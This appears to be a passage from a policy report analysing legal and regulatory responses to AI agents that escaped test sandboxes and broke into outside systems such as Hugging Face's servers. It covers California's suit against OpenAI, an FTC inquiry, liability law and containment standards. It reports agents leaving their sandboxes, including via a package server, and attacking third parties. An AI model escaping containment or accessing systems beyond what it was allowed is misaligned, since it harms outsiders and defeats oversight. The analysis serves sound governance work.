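California opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI before suing the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that its public assurances about secure sandboxes and constant monitoring were misleading. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That number may include minor cases, since the complaint's introduction doesn't define loss of control.

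The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted the 80 losses of control, the maximum would be about $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer misled by a false assurance, and there were one million of them in California, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

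The other law concerns public nuisance, a harm to the community at large that a court can order somebody to end. California courts ask whether the harm is substantial and whether it outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. This resembles the third condition for a proportionate test, which weighs the information gained against the remaining risk. A 2017 decision by a California appeals court is a precedent for using the doctrine against an industry. It required paint companies that had knowingly promoted lead paint for homes to help pay for removing it. But lead paint was in a very large number of houses, whereas OpenAI's agents harmed a handful of organisations, so California will have to rely largely on the danger to everyone else with a computer on the internet. OpenAI can answer that it has since rebuilt its research environment, which leaves less for a court to end.

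California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Similar incidents at other developers are a good argument for a rule that covers all of them, but a weaker defence of OpenAI, whose own staff saw agents reaching other systems two weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

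If California wins, a judge may in effect write containment rules for one company. These rules would probably influence other developers, and small evaluators might end up copying them. But the court would hear only from the two sides in the case, which would not include those evaluators.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September. Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents about the safety incidents. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

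The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, it would compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what the company did. An unfairness case could challenge the test itself, but the agency would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". Neither the open-source maintainer in AISI's incident nor Hugging Face could reasonably have avoided becoming a target. It is less clear that they count as consumers, though the FTC has often protected small businesses under this law. A first violation usually leads to an order governing the company's future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

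### When an agent breaks in without instruction

A person who broke into Hugging Face's servers with stolen logins would very probably have committed a crime. Applying the same laws to a tester whose AI agent did the same is much harder, because those laws depend on what somebody intended or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". The agent's apparent intentions don't count because it is not a legal person, and the tester intended it to attack a different machine.

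A court could infer intention from what the tester knew, which differed across the three sets of incidents. Anthropic believed its test was offline, so it would be very hard to show that it intended any outside access. AISI knew that its agents had internet access but expected them to use it to download tools. OpenAI had been told that agents were reaching other systems and let the run continue. Even that looks more like carelessness than intention, and carelessness is not normally enough for an offence of intentional access. An exception is wilful blindness, where somebody strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it.

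State law may reach further. California's computer crime statute covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" any computer, and a tester who starts an agent arguably causes what it does. The statute still requires knowledge, and it is unsettled whether knowing that an agent might go out of scope is enough. The UK's Computer Misuse Act raises a similar problem, because the person must know that the access is unauthorised.

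If liability depends on what a tester knew, these rules can discourage monitoring, because detailed logs are evidence of that knowledge. A tester who never looks can more easily plead ignorance. A court could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to monitor a dangerous test as careless in itself.

A civil claim for negligence would do this, since the victim doesn't have to prove intent. The victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the tester failed to take reasonable care. A California law from 2025, AB 316, also prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019, in a case about a gas leak, that businesses generally cannot recover purely financial losses caused by negligence. Hugging Face's costs were presumably mostly staff time and replacement credentials, so a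 court would have to decide whether unauthorised access to a server counts as property damage or whether some special relationship justifies an exception. Small victims may therefore have no practical way to recover their losses.

### Four ways to close the gap

**Binding technical standards** would specify the containment itself. A law could require testers to block all outbound access by default and check the network before each run. Compliance would be easy to inspect, and the network check would have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environments within minutes. The same rule would apply to every tester, so careful testers would not lose time relative to careless ones. The objection is that technical rules become outdated and can miss the real weakness. OpenAI's containers would have passed a rule that banned direct internet connections, because the agents went through the package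 server. The standard would have to cover every route, including shared services and DNS, and would need frequent revision. Small evaluators would also find it harder to comply.

**Outcome-based duties with audit** let testers choose their methods. The law would require that no test affect an outsider's system without consent, and independent auditors would check whether the precautions were good enough. This approach adapts well to new kinds of test. It would also have applied to the tip form in Philadelphia, which no network standard would have flagged if live access had been allowed. But rare failures are hard to rule out in advance, so auditors would still have to judge the precautions one by one. There are few qualified auditors, and most depend on developers for access. A regulator that could order access would remove that dependence but would need its own expert staff.

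**Incident reporting** is the least burdensome option, and it helps testers learn from one another. If OpenAI had been required to share its May and June warnings, AISI might have reconsidered open internet access for its late-July test. But reporting does not prevent incidents by itself, and current definitions exclude most of the events testers could learn from. A better duty would cover near misses, such as any unplanned outside connection.

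Developers may report less if they expect reports to be used against them. Other companies' lawyers will notice that California's complaint cites OpenAI's admission of over 80 losses of control. Aviation encourages reporting by protecting the people who report. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, who receive some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. A similar scheme for AI tests could protect developers who report near misses promptly and completely, while leaving prosecutors free to act on actual harm.

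**Liability** makes the tester pay for harm, which gives it a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions without waiting for a regulator. Strict liability, under which the victim need not prove carelessness, would also remove the advantage of not looking for problems. It would help people like the maintainer, who gained nothing from the test. But many victims never learn who was responsible, which weakens the tester's incentive. Suppose an open connection has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $20,000, so a tester certain to have to pay should be willing to spend up to that amount on closing it. If victims trace only one incident in four to its source, the expected payment is $5,000, and a $10,000 precaution no longer seems worthwhile to the tester. Anthropic took about six months to find its own January incident, and outsiders would have had much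 more difficulty finding it. A payment also cannot undo a catastrophe whose damage exceeds the company's assets.

Binding standards make most sense for the network, where the requirement is clear and testers can check it easily. A sensible law would require a closed network by default, with a written justification and independent approval for any exception. An outcome-based duty suits questions that depend more on judgement, such as whether the monitoring is good enough for a particular model. Strict liability for damage to outsiders would then give testers a reason to go beyond the minimum, and regulators could use near-miss reports to find where the standard had fallen behind. All these rules should apply to anyone who builds or runs a test, including government institutes and contractors, because an attack on an outsider's server does the same harm when the agent comes from a public body.
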